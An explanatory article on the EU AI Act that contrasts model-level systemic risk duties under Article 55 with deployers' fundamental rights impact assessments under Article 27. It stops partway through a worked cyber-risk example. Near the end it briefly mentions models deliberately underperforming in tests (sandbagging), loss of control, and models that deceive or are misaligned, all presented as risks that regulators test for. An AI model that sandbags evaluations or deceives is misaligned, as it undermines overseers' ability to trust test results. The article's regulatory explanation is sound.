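# Model-level systemic risk assessment and use-level fundamental rights assessment in the EU AI Act

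## Why the AI Act has two assessments

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Most of the Act regulates uses of AI. It bans a few practices, sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the award of welfare benefits, and places light duties or none on most other uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into products such as chatbots, search tools and office software.

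Two articles of the EU AI Act require an assessment of harm to fundamental rights, one at the level of the model and the other at the level of use. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers that come with a model's unusual capabilities. Article 27 requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start. The FRIA examines how the use could affect people.

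### Models, systems and who answers for them

Suppose a company trains a large language model. A software firm builds the model into a tool that screens applications for housing benefit, and a city welfare office licenses the tool and uses it. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines their roles. A provider develops a general-purpose model or an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, so the company is the provider of the model and the software firm is the provider of the system. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so the welfare office is the deployer. The people applying for housing benefit have none of these roles, but the welfare office has to consider their rights.

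A single firm can hold several roles at once. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law), a company that puts its own model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot to the public has also placed the model on the market. It must therefore meet the duties for models as well as those for systems.

The same recital distinguishes models from systems. A model is an essential component of an AI system, and it becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. This clarifies the distinction only a little, because Article 3 defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found many definitions of "AI system" but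 few of "AI model", and those few were often derived from the definition of a system. The paper proposes defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus its other components, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs.

Where the line between model and system falls can decide who has to fix a problem. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case over AlienChat, a chat application that produced obscene material. The court blamed the application's developers rather than the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the behaviour. They compare this case with Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. The Italian data protection authority objected to how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the model, but it restricted only the service, and the data may have stayed embedded in the model after the service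 came back.

The two levels also differ in what assessors can know. A high-risk system has an "intended purpose" under the Act, which is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, marketing and technical documentation. Because the benefit-screening tool has one, the welfare office can list the people it will affect and ask what happens to a family whose application is wrongly flagged. The developer of the underlying model can't do this, since thousands of firms may build different products on it. But the developer can test whether the model would help someone attack a power grid, which the welfare office has neither the access nor any reason to do. Assessing only one level would therefore miss either the dangers that come from a model's capabilities or the harm to people affected by a particular use.

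### What the Charter protects

The "fundamental rights" in the Act are those set out in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has 54 articles and the same legal force as the EU treaties. The Charter covers human dignity, the right to life, the ban on torture, private life, personal data, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, equality between women and men, the rights of the child, and the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial. It also covers social security and fair working conditions.

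The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It mostly does not bind private companies directly. Both assessments therefore extend its reach a little by requiring companies to examine effects on rights that courts would enforce mainly against governments.

The EU can restrict most of these rights by law if the restriction is proportionate and leaves the core of the right intact. For example, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban limits freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but the legislators argue in a recital that it is proportionate and leaves the core of both rights intact. An assessment of effects on rights therefore has to establish whether a system interferes with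 a right and, if so, whether the interference is justified, and an accident rate is not enough to determine either.

### How the two duties arose

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained neither assessment. It sorted AI systems by use and placed most of the burden on the companies that build high-risk ones. The draft did not address general-purpose models, and a law that bases duties on a product's intended purpose is hard to apply to a product without one. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* connects the later inclusion of these models with the rapid spread of generative AI. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed rules for general-purpose systems in December 2022, and Parliament proposed rules for "foundation models" in June 2023. The final text gives every provider of a general-purpose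 model basic duties, and Article 55 adds the systemic risk duties for the most capable models.

By contrast, Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the FRIA to Parliament, which pressed for it against the Commission's proposal and ended with a compromise. Parliament's amendments of June 2023 would have required public and private deployers to carry out an FRIA for all high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except those for critical infrastructure. Deployers would also have had to try to involve representatives of the people affected, and could not have used a system if they found no plan for mitigating its harms.

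The final negotiations narrowed this considerably. Article 27 of the EU AI Act covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. The negotiations removed the duty to refrain and excluded private employers that rank job applicants with AI. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, calls the result a step forward but criticises its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The scope does seem limited, since it excludes whole classes of deployer whose decisions can affect a person as much as a city council's. Whether the narrowing was a mistake depends partly on what other law already requires of those deployers.

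The Digital Omnibus changed two paragraphs of Article 27 that concern paperwork, but it did not change the list of deployers. A deployer can now reuse or cross-refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires for risky processing of personal data.

### The two assessments side by side

| | Model-level assessment (Article 55) | Use-level assessment, or FRIA (Article 27) |
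|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems |
| What they assess | The model, including risks from its development, its release and its use | One deployer's use of a high-risk system within its own processes |
| When | By the time the model reaches the EU market, and from then on | Before first use, with updates when the facts change |
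| Against which harms | Systemic risks at EU level: serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale | Specific risks of harm to the groups of people whom this use is likely to affect |
| Who receives the result | The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models | The market surveillance authority, usually a national body |

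The provider of the high-risk system, the software firm in the example, comes between the two and has its own risk-management duty under Article 9.

Both entries in the table's last row need a qualification. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office but does not prescribe a form for the assessment. The format comes from the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, whose signatories send the AI Office a Model Report. A FRIA does not always go to a national authority. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, over systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, and over deployers within that group. EU institutions that use AI answer to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

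The two assessments also differ in what must follow from a bad finding, which the table does not show. A model provider must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. A deployer must describe its human oversight and the measures it will take if the risks materialise, and must notify the authority of the results. Article 27 does not expressly require the deployer to reduce a risk before using the system, or to refrain from using it. A welfare office that records a serious risk and a plan for handling complaints has done most of what Article 27 requires, though other provisions may still prevent it from going ahead.

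### The dates that now apply

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office received information from providers during that year and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Since 2 August 2026 it can also demand information, require access to a model for testing, order measures to reduce risk, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission describes the dialogues as its first choice and the powers as a means to use when dialogue is not enough. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

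The FRIA was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. The regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), entered into force on 27 July. The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. High-risk systems inside regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, but that date doesn't affect the FRIA, which applies only to Annex III systems. Guidance from before the summer of 2026, including CECU's, still gives the old date.

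Legislators agreed to the delay because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not yet in place. Parliament backed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The AI Office has yet to provide the questionnaire that deployers will fill in, but the Commission has sought feedback on a draft (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). As of December 2026, the model-level assessment is an enforceable duty, but no deployer in the EU has to carry out a FRIA yet.

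### What happens to systems already in use

Many deployers will still not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) on 2 December 2027. Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, as amended, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was already on the market or in service before the start date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers, so this grace period suspends the FRIA as well as the provider's duties. Article 111 defines the start date as the date of application of Chapter III, which has several, but for Annex III systems the sensible reading is 2 December 2027.

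Suppose the welfare office's screening tool went into service in 2025. Article 111 of the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" to comply by 2 August 2030. Components of certain large EU databases have until the end of that year. The office would then be assessing a tool that had been sorting applications for five years, even though the duty is to assess before first use.

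A bank's credit-scoring system is not intended for public authorities, so no final compliance deadline applies, and the bank may never have to carry out a FRIA for it as long as the design does not change. The same could be true of a private company that runs a public service, if its software was not intended for public authorities, though the Act's wording is open to dispute. The bank must still meet its GDPR duties.

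The grace period also applies to the product rather than the customer. According to a recital, the decisive date is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market. Later units of the same type may go into service without additional obligations as long as the design is unchanged. On that reading, a second bank could adopt the product in 2029 and owe no FRIA, even though nobody had examined its effect on that bank's customers. The recital is aimed mainly at manufacturers, so a court might treat a new deployer's first use more strictly. A deployer that relies on the grace period should at least get written confirmation from its supplier of the date and the unchanged design.

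Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's original recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An older system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there may be nothing to compare the change with. The test is especially awkward for tools built on general-purpose models, because suppliers often replace the model inside. Replacing a language model with its successor changes the tool's design on any ordinary reading, and the change is hard to call insignificant if the new model behaves differently towards applicants. The grace period for such tools could therefore be short.

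## Deciding which assessments a model and its use require

The need for a systemic risk assessment depends on how capable the model is, while a deployer's need for a FRIA depends on what the system is for and who is using it, so either can be required without the other. A bank can need a FRIA for a scoring model small enough to run on a laptop, while a product built on one of the most expensive models in the world may need no assessment at the level of use. It helps to consider the model first and then the use, and to ask the questions for each in order, because an early "no" usually settles whether that assessment is needed.

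### Whether the model is general-purpose

Article 55 covers only general-purpose models. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), such a model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into a variety of other systems. A large language model easily meets this definition, but a model that only predicts loan defaults does not, however much computing power went into it.

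For cases in between, Commission guidance gives a rule of thumb that is only indicative. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, the rule is that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication or addition.

### Whether training took more than 10^25 operations

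Under Article 51, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

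Anyone who knows the size of a language model and the amount of text it learned from can estimate this figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short fragments of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four.

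Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

This is just below the threshold. If the model had 200 billion parameters and were trained on the same text, the result would double to 1.8 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time would need only about 3.6 × 10^24 operations for the same 15 trillion tokens, well below the threshold. The count is also "cumulative", which according to the Act's recitals means it includes other work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The 100-billion-parameter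 model is only 1 × 10^24 operations below the threshold. If its provider uses another 1.2 × 10^24 on further training, the total comes to 1.02 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. A provider that counts only the first run could therefore get the wrong answer, and this risk grows as developers put more of their compute into later stages of training.

The compute threshold appears to have stayed the same from the Act's passage to early December 2026. Article 51, in the version on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example as algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that updates details of a law. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal Commission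 note that prioritised a review of the threshold for that year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

There is a good case for reviewing the threshold, because it is now far below the compute used to train leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports an estimate by Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, that these models take roughly 10^27 operations to train. Sacks was arguing against an American proposal with the same cutoff, so he had reason to stress the gap, but even a much smaller gap would matter. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and that standard rises every year while the threshold is fixed. The presumption therefore increasingly covers models some way behind the leaders. But better training methods also let developers get more capability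 from the same compute, so a model below 10^25 may now do things that once required a model above it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the models that lag behind, but it would also miss more of the models that are capable despite using less compute.

### Designation and rebuttal

Article 55 can also apply to a model below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

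The remaining criteria concern a model's reach. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The number of registered end-users also counts. The 100-billion-parameter model could therefore still be subject to systemic risk duties if it were capable enough and thousands of European firms used it. Reaching 10,000 business users does not trigger those duties by itself, because the Commission must still weigh the criteria and decide.

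A provider whose model meets the threshold can try to rebut the presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because the provider normally fixes the model's size and training data in advance, the two weeks may start before training ends. With the notification, the provider can submit arguments that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation, and must give new reasons.

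The provider of the 200-billion-parameter model could argue that the model poses no systemic risk, because such a risk must by definition be specific to high-impact capabilities. If tests show that the model is well behind the leading models, it arguably has no such capabilities. On Sacks's estimate, leading models take more than fifty times as much compute, but this difference alone doesn't prove that the provider's model is less capable, because a well-trained small model can outperform a poorly trained large one. The provider needs evidence of what its model can do, so it has to carry out part of the assessment to show that the rest isn't required.

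Outsiders can rarely check the compute figure, since many developers do not publish the size of their models or training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The AI Office can at least request information from model providers, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

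A welfare office or a bank does not need to calculate a model's training compute, because its duties are the same whether the model was trained with 10^22 operations or 10^27.

### Whether the use is high-risk

The assessment a use requires depends first on Annex III, which groups sensitive uses into eight areas. The law firm Arthur Cox lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system falls under the annex only if its provider intends it for one of the specific uses named within those areas.

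The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the fullest guide to those uses, with more than 130 pages of examples. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, picks out several that show how much the classification depends on context. A system that grades university students is high-risk, but the same system in a language-learning app that leads to no qualification is not. Predicting whether a particular person will become a victim of crime is high-risk, while predicting whether crime will occur at a particular place is not. The draft treats several AI systems as one if they work together and the output of each influences a decision. A supplier therefore can't avoid the classification by splitting a benefits tool into a component that summarises claims and another that scores them.

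Some systems with a listed use still escape. Article 6(3) takes a system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews the result.
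- It performs a task that is only preparatory to the assessment.

Suppliers will probably want to use the last condition most, because almost any tool that leaves the final decision to a human can look preparatory. The condition is narrow under the draft. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory. A tool that organises CV information so that recruiters can search it may qualify for an exception, but one that scores each applicant out of ten does not, even if a recruiter then reads every application.

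A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the exceptions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as economic situation, health, reliability or performance at work. Most tools that score or rank individuals therefore cannot use the exceptions. The definition may also cover some tools that seem harmless, such as a CV organiser, because sorting applicants by inferred seniority evaluates something about them.

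The provider makes this classification first. If it concludes that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, it must document its reasons before the system goes on the market, register the system, and show the documentation to the authorities on request. The deployer will normally rely on the provider's classification, but Article 27 still applies to a high-risk system that the provider has misclassified. A city that buys a benefits tool labelled "not high-risk" should therefore ask to see the provider's reasons.

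### Assistants that can do almost anything

All this is manageable when a system has only one use. It is harder with a general-purpose assistant, because the same assistant that drafts emails can also rank job applicants, a use its supplier may never have mentioned.

Under the European Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including instructions, contracts, usage policies and advertising. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will be taken to include those uses, and the system will count as high-risk. This applies in particular where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service does not prevent this classification if the provider's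 examples or marketing promote them. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

The argument for this approach is fairly strong. Without it, a supplier could sell an assistant to hundreds of personnel departments without mentioning recruitment, and no one would bear the heavier duties. But the approach fits poorly with the Act's definition of intended purpose as the use that the provider *specifies*, because a provider that doesn't mention recruitment has hardly specified it. The draft also accepts that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" falls outside the intended purpose, yet it uses foreseeability as a sign of what that purpose is. The two points are compatible, since a use that the provider never ruled out is not obviously misuse, but a court could well disagree.

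Taken literally, the approach would seem to require a FRIA from a city that licenses such an assistant only to take minutes at meetings. If the assistant is high-risk because its supplier never excluded benefit decisions, the city is "deploying a high-risk AI system" whatever it uses the assistant for. This can hardly be the aim, because the assessment concerns the people whom the city's own use is likely to affect. It makes more sense to tie the duty to what the city does with the assistant.

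When a supplier properly excludes high-risk uses, responsibility for those uses shifts to its customers. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A city that uses an assistant to rank benefit claims, despite clear instructions not to, may therefore become both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. It would have to run the risk-management process that Article 9 requires of providers and also carry out a FRIA, which few cities are equipped to do.

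The guidelines are still a draft. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* recounts that the Commission missed the deadline of 2 February 2026 set by Article 6. It published the draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the consultation was extended to 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. That version does not appear to be out as of early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading, so a supplier that departs from it should keep a careful record of its reasons.

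### Which deployers owe a FRIA

A high-risk use requires a FRIA only if the deployer belongs to one of the two groups that Article 27 covers. The difference between these groups is easy to miss.

Public bodies and private entities that provide public services must carry out a FRIA for every use in Annex III except those in critical infrastructure, such as managing road traffic or the water supply. A city must therefore carry out a FRIA when it uses AI to screen job applicants or assess benefit claims.

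For other private deployers, the duty depends on the use alone. They must carry out a FRIA if they use AI to evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A bank must therefore carry out one for scoring loan applicants but not for screening job candidates, and an insurer must carry out one for pricing health cover but not car insurance. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, but a bank that uses one model for both purposes can't rely on that exclusion for its credit decisions.

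The duty's coverage is least certain for private entities that provide public services, a category the Act does not define. A recital gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. A private hospital or a housing association that allocates subsidised flats should probably assume it is covered. A private electricity supplier is a harder case, because everyone needs its service but it may operate in an ordinary competitive market. The European Commission has attached a draft explanatory notice to its FRIA template that addresses which deployers the duty covers, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

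Police forces have an extra reason to carry out a FRIA. The Act bans law enforcement from using real-time facial recognition and similar identification in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person. Under Article 5, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, a force can get authorisation to use an exception only if it has completed a FRIA. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the ban took effect in February 2025, so this condition seems to apply already, ahead of the general start date for FRIAs.

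### Six cases

The table shows how the tests apply to six invented cases. In these cases, each "frontier model" took more than 10^25 operations to train and is on the EU market, the FRIA duty has started, and no grace period applies.

| Case | Model-level assessment | High-risk use | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A city ranks benefit claims with an assistant built on a frontier model | Yes, by the model's provider | Yes, if the ranking evaluates eligibility | Yes, by the city |
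| B. A bank scores credit with a small special-purpose model | No, the model is not general-purpose | Yes, creditworthiness | Yes, by the bank |
| C. A private retailer screens CVs with a tool built on a frontier model | Yes, by the model's provider | Yes, recruitment | No, the retailer is a private employer |
| D. A companion chatbot runs on a frontier model | Yes, by the model's provider | Usually not | No |
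| E. An image generator uses an open-weight model below the threshold | No, unless the Commission designates the model | No | No |
| F. A laboratory uses an unreleased model internally | No, while the use stays within the research exemption | No listed use | No |

Only Case A can require both assessments, and whether it does depends on how the assistant ranks claims. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An assistant that ranks the strongest claims first is evaluating eligibility. It is also profiling the applicants, so no exception is available. If it only sorts claims by order of arrival, it performs a narrow procedural task and the city probably does not have to carry out a FRIA. Ranking by urgency is harder to classify. It determines who waits rather than who gets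 paid, but a family that waits three months for housing benefit may lose its home, so it is safer for the city to carry out the FRIA in that case.

The retailer in case C does not have to carry out a FRIA, although its tool runs on a far more powerful model than the bank's in case B. A municipal hospital that used the retailer's tool in the same way would have to carry one out.

Annex III does not list companionship, so the companion chatbot for lonely people in Case D is normally outside the high-risk class, even if some users come to harm. But the annex does list emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A chatbot that infers a user's mood from their voice or face may well meet that definition and become high-risk, while one that uses only typed messages does not. Even if the chatbot is high-risk, the company behind it would not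 have to carry out a FRIA, because it is neither a public body nor a provider of public services.

In case E, the image model may well be general-purpose. The Act's recitals, which Prighter quotes, give large generative models as a typical example and mention images alongside text, audio and video. Being general-purpose makes no difference to the model-level assessment as long as the model stays below 10^25 operations. The open weights make no difference either, since the Act's concessions for open-source models do not extend to models with systemic risk. The Commission could in theory designate the model as having systemic risk, but a model that people download freely may have few registered users to count. The Digital Omnibus's ban on non-consensual sexual images applies to the generator from December 2026, whether or not anyone has to assess it.

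## Carrying out the model-level assessment

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
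- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 sets no method for estimating risk and no limit on acceptable risk. The Code of Practice supplies a method but leaves the limit largely to the provider. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts whom the Commission appointed, turns Article 55's four duties into ten commitments. It is the only one of the Code's three chapters that deals with systemic risk.

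### Who follows the Code

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Fewer companies than that probably have to carry out the assessment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signing the safety chapter is optional for a provider that neither develops nor intends to develop a model with systemic risk. The chapter's drafters say in a statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties.

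In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) undertakes to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it may treat their adherence as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) overstates the benefit of signing by calling it a presumption of conformity. Under the guidelines, that presumption is reserved for harmonised standards, the official European technical standards that will eventually replace the Code. The Code's objectives also state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could follow every measure and still, in principle, breach Article 55.

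A provider that has not signed the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission expects it to explain how its measures meet the Act, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code. The provider should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will understand its methods less well. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives, so a provider that does not sign still has to measure itself against the Code. The AI Office has begun to check compliance. According to Mätzler, its first information requests, in August 2026, included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

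### When the assessment takes place

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, its standing procedure for all its models. The Framework describes how the signatory will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. After that, it must review the Framework at least every 12 months.

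Throughout a model's life, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute or number of users, and it monitors the model after release. Before the model reaches the market, the company must also complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. It must do another full assessment later if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

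### Two ways into the assessment

A risk can enter the full assessment in two ways under Measure 2.1 of the Code. Four specified systemic risks enter automatically: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company can't leave any of them out as irrelevant to its model, although its analysis may show that the risk is low.

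The company identifies all other risks through an open search. It lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, working from five broad types: risks to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security and society at large. It takes into account what it has learned from its own and similar models, as well as information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. It then analyses the nature and sources of each listed risk and decides which are systemic.

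| | Specified systemic risks | Risks from the open search |
|---|---|---|
| How the risk enters | Automatically | Only if the company finds that it is systemic |
| Scenarios, evaluations, modelling and estimates | Always necessary | Necessary once the company has identified the risk |
| Criteria for acceptance | Measurable tiers that the company defines by capability | The same kind of tiers or, if these are unsuitable, other appropriate criteria |

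Fundamental rights matter mainly in the open search. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out that the four specified risks barely refer to these rights. The exception is harmful manipulation, whose definition mentions damage to fundamental rights and exploitation based on protected characteristics.

Rights appear more often in Appendix 1.3, where Samwald and colleagues list possible sources of systemic risk. The relevant ones include:

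- capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights"
- capabilities to manipulate, persuade or deceive
- discriminatory bias
- a tendency to "hallucinate" (make things up), to produce misinformation or to obscure sources
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
- lawlessness, which includes acting without reasonable regard for the legally protected interests of the people affected

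*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study that compares existing benchmarks with these lists, says that providers must evaluate the listed capabilities and tendencies. The Code, however, treats them only as potential sources for providers to consider when identifying systemic risks, so listing discriminatory bias does not by itself oblige providers to test for it.

### A specified risk: model-assisted cyber attack

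Suppose the company whose model is used in the welfare office's screening tool is about to release a more capable successor. The company must assess the risk that the new model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, either by making them much easier for people with little skill or by making them much more damaging.

The company first writes scenarios, such as one in which a small criminal group with no experience of industrial systems uses the model to break into the control network of a regional power grid and cause an outage. It then gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model. It might study past attacks on power grids, interview security experts and look at what rival models can already do.

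The company then evaluates the model. It could ask the model to break into a simulated network, or run a "human uplift" study that compares how far people get with and without the model. The Code also requires open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Evaluators need suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Adequately qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. If the company searches early and can't find any, it may go ahead without them but has to allow for the added uncertainty.

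The evaluators must also get the best performance they can out of the model, a process called elicitation. They might give it better tools, more computing time or extra training. At a minimum, the Code requires elicitation to match what the attackers in the scenario could do themselves and how people are likely to use the model. Elicitation must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms during a test (sandbagging).

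Risk modelling then connects the test results to the harm. For the power grid, the company can break the attack into stages and multiply the chance of success at each one:

P(outage) = P(entry) × P(control, given entry) × P(outage, given control)

Suppose the criminals would succeed at these stages 5%, 10% and 20% of the time without the model. Their overall chance of success is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. If the model triples their chances at the first two stages, the overall chance rises to 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.009, or nine in 1,000. The model has made an outage nine times as likely, even though it did not more than triple the chance of success at any single stage.

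The company must estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm, but it doesn't have to use numbers. The Code also accepts a score such as "moderate" or "critical", or a matrix that combines probability and severity, such as "unlikely" with "high impact". Numbers would make the reasoning easier to check, but they can look more precise than the evidence justifies, especially for attacks that have never happened.

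Finally, the company compares the risk with its tiers, which are levels of risk that it defines in its Framework. For specified risks, the tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For example, the company might set a tier at the point where the model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a difficult simulated network without human help.

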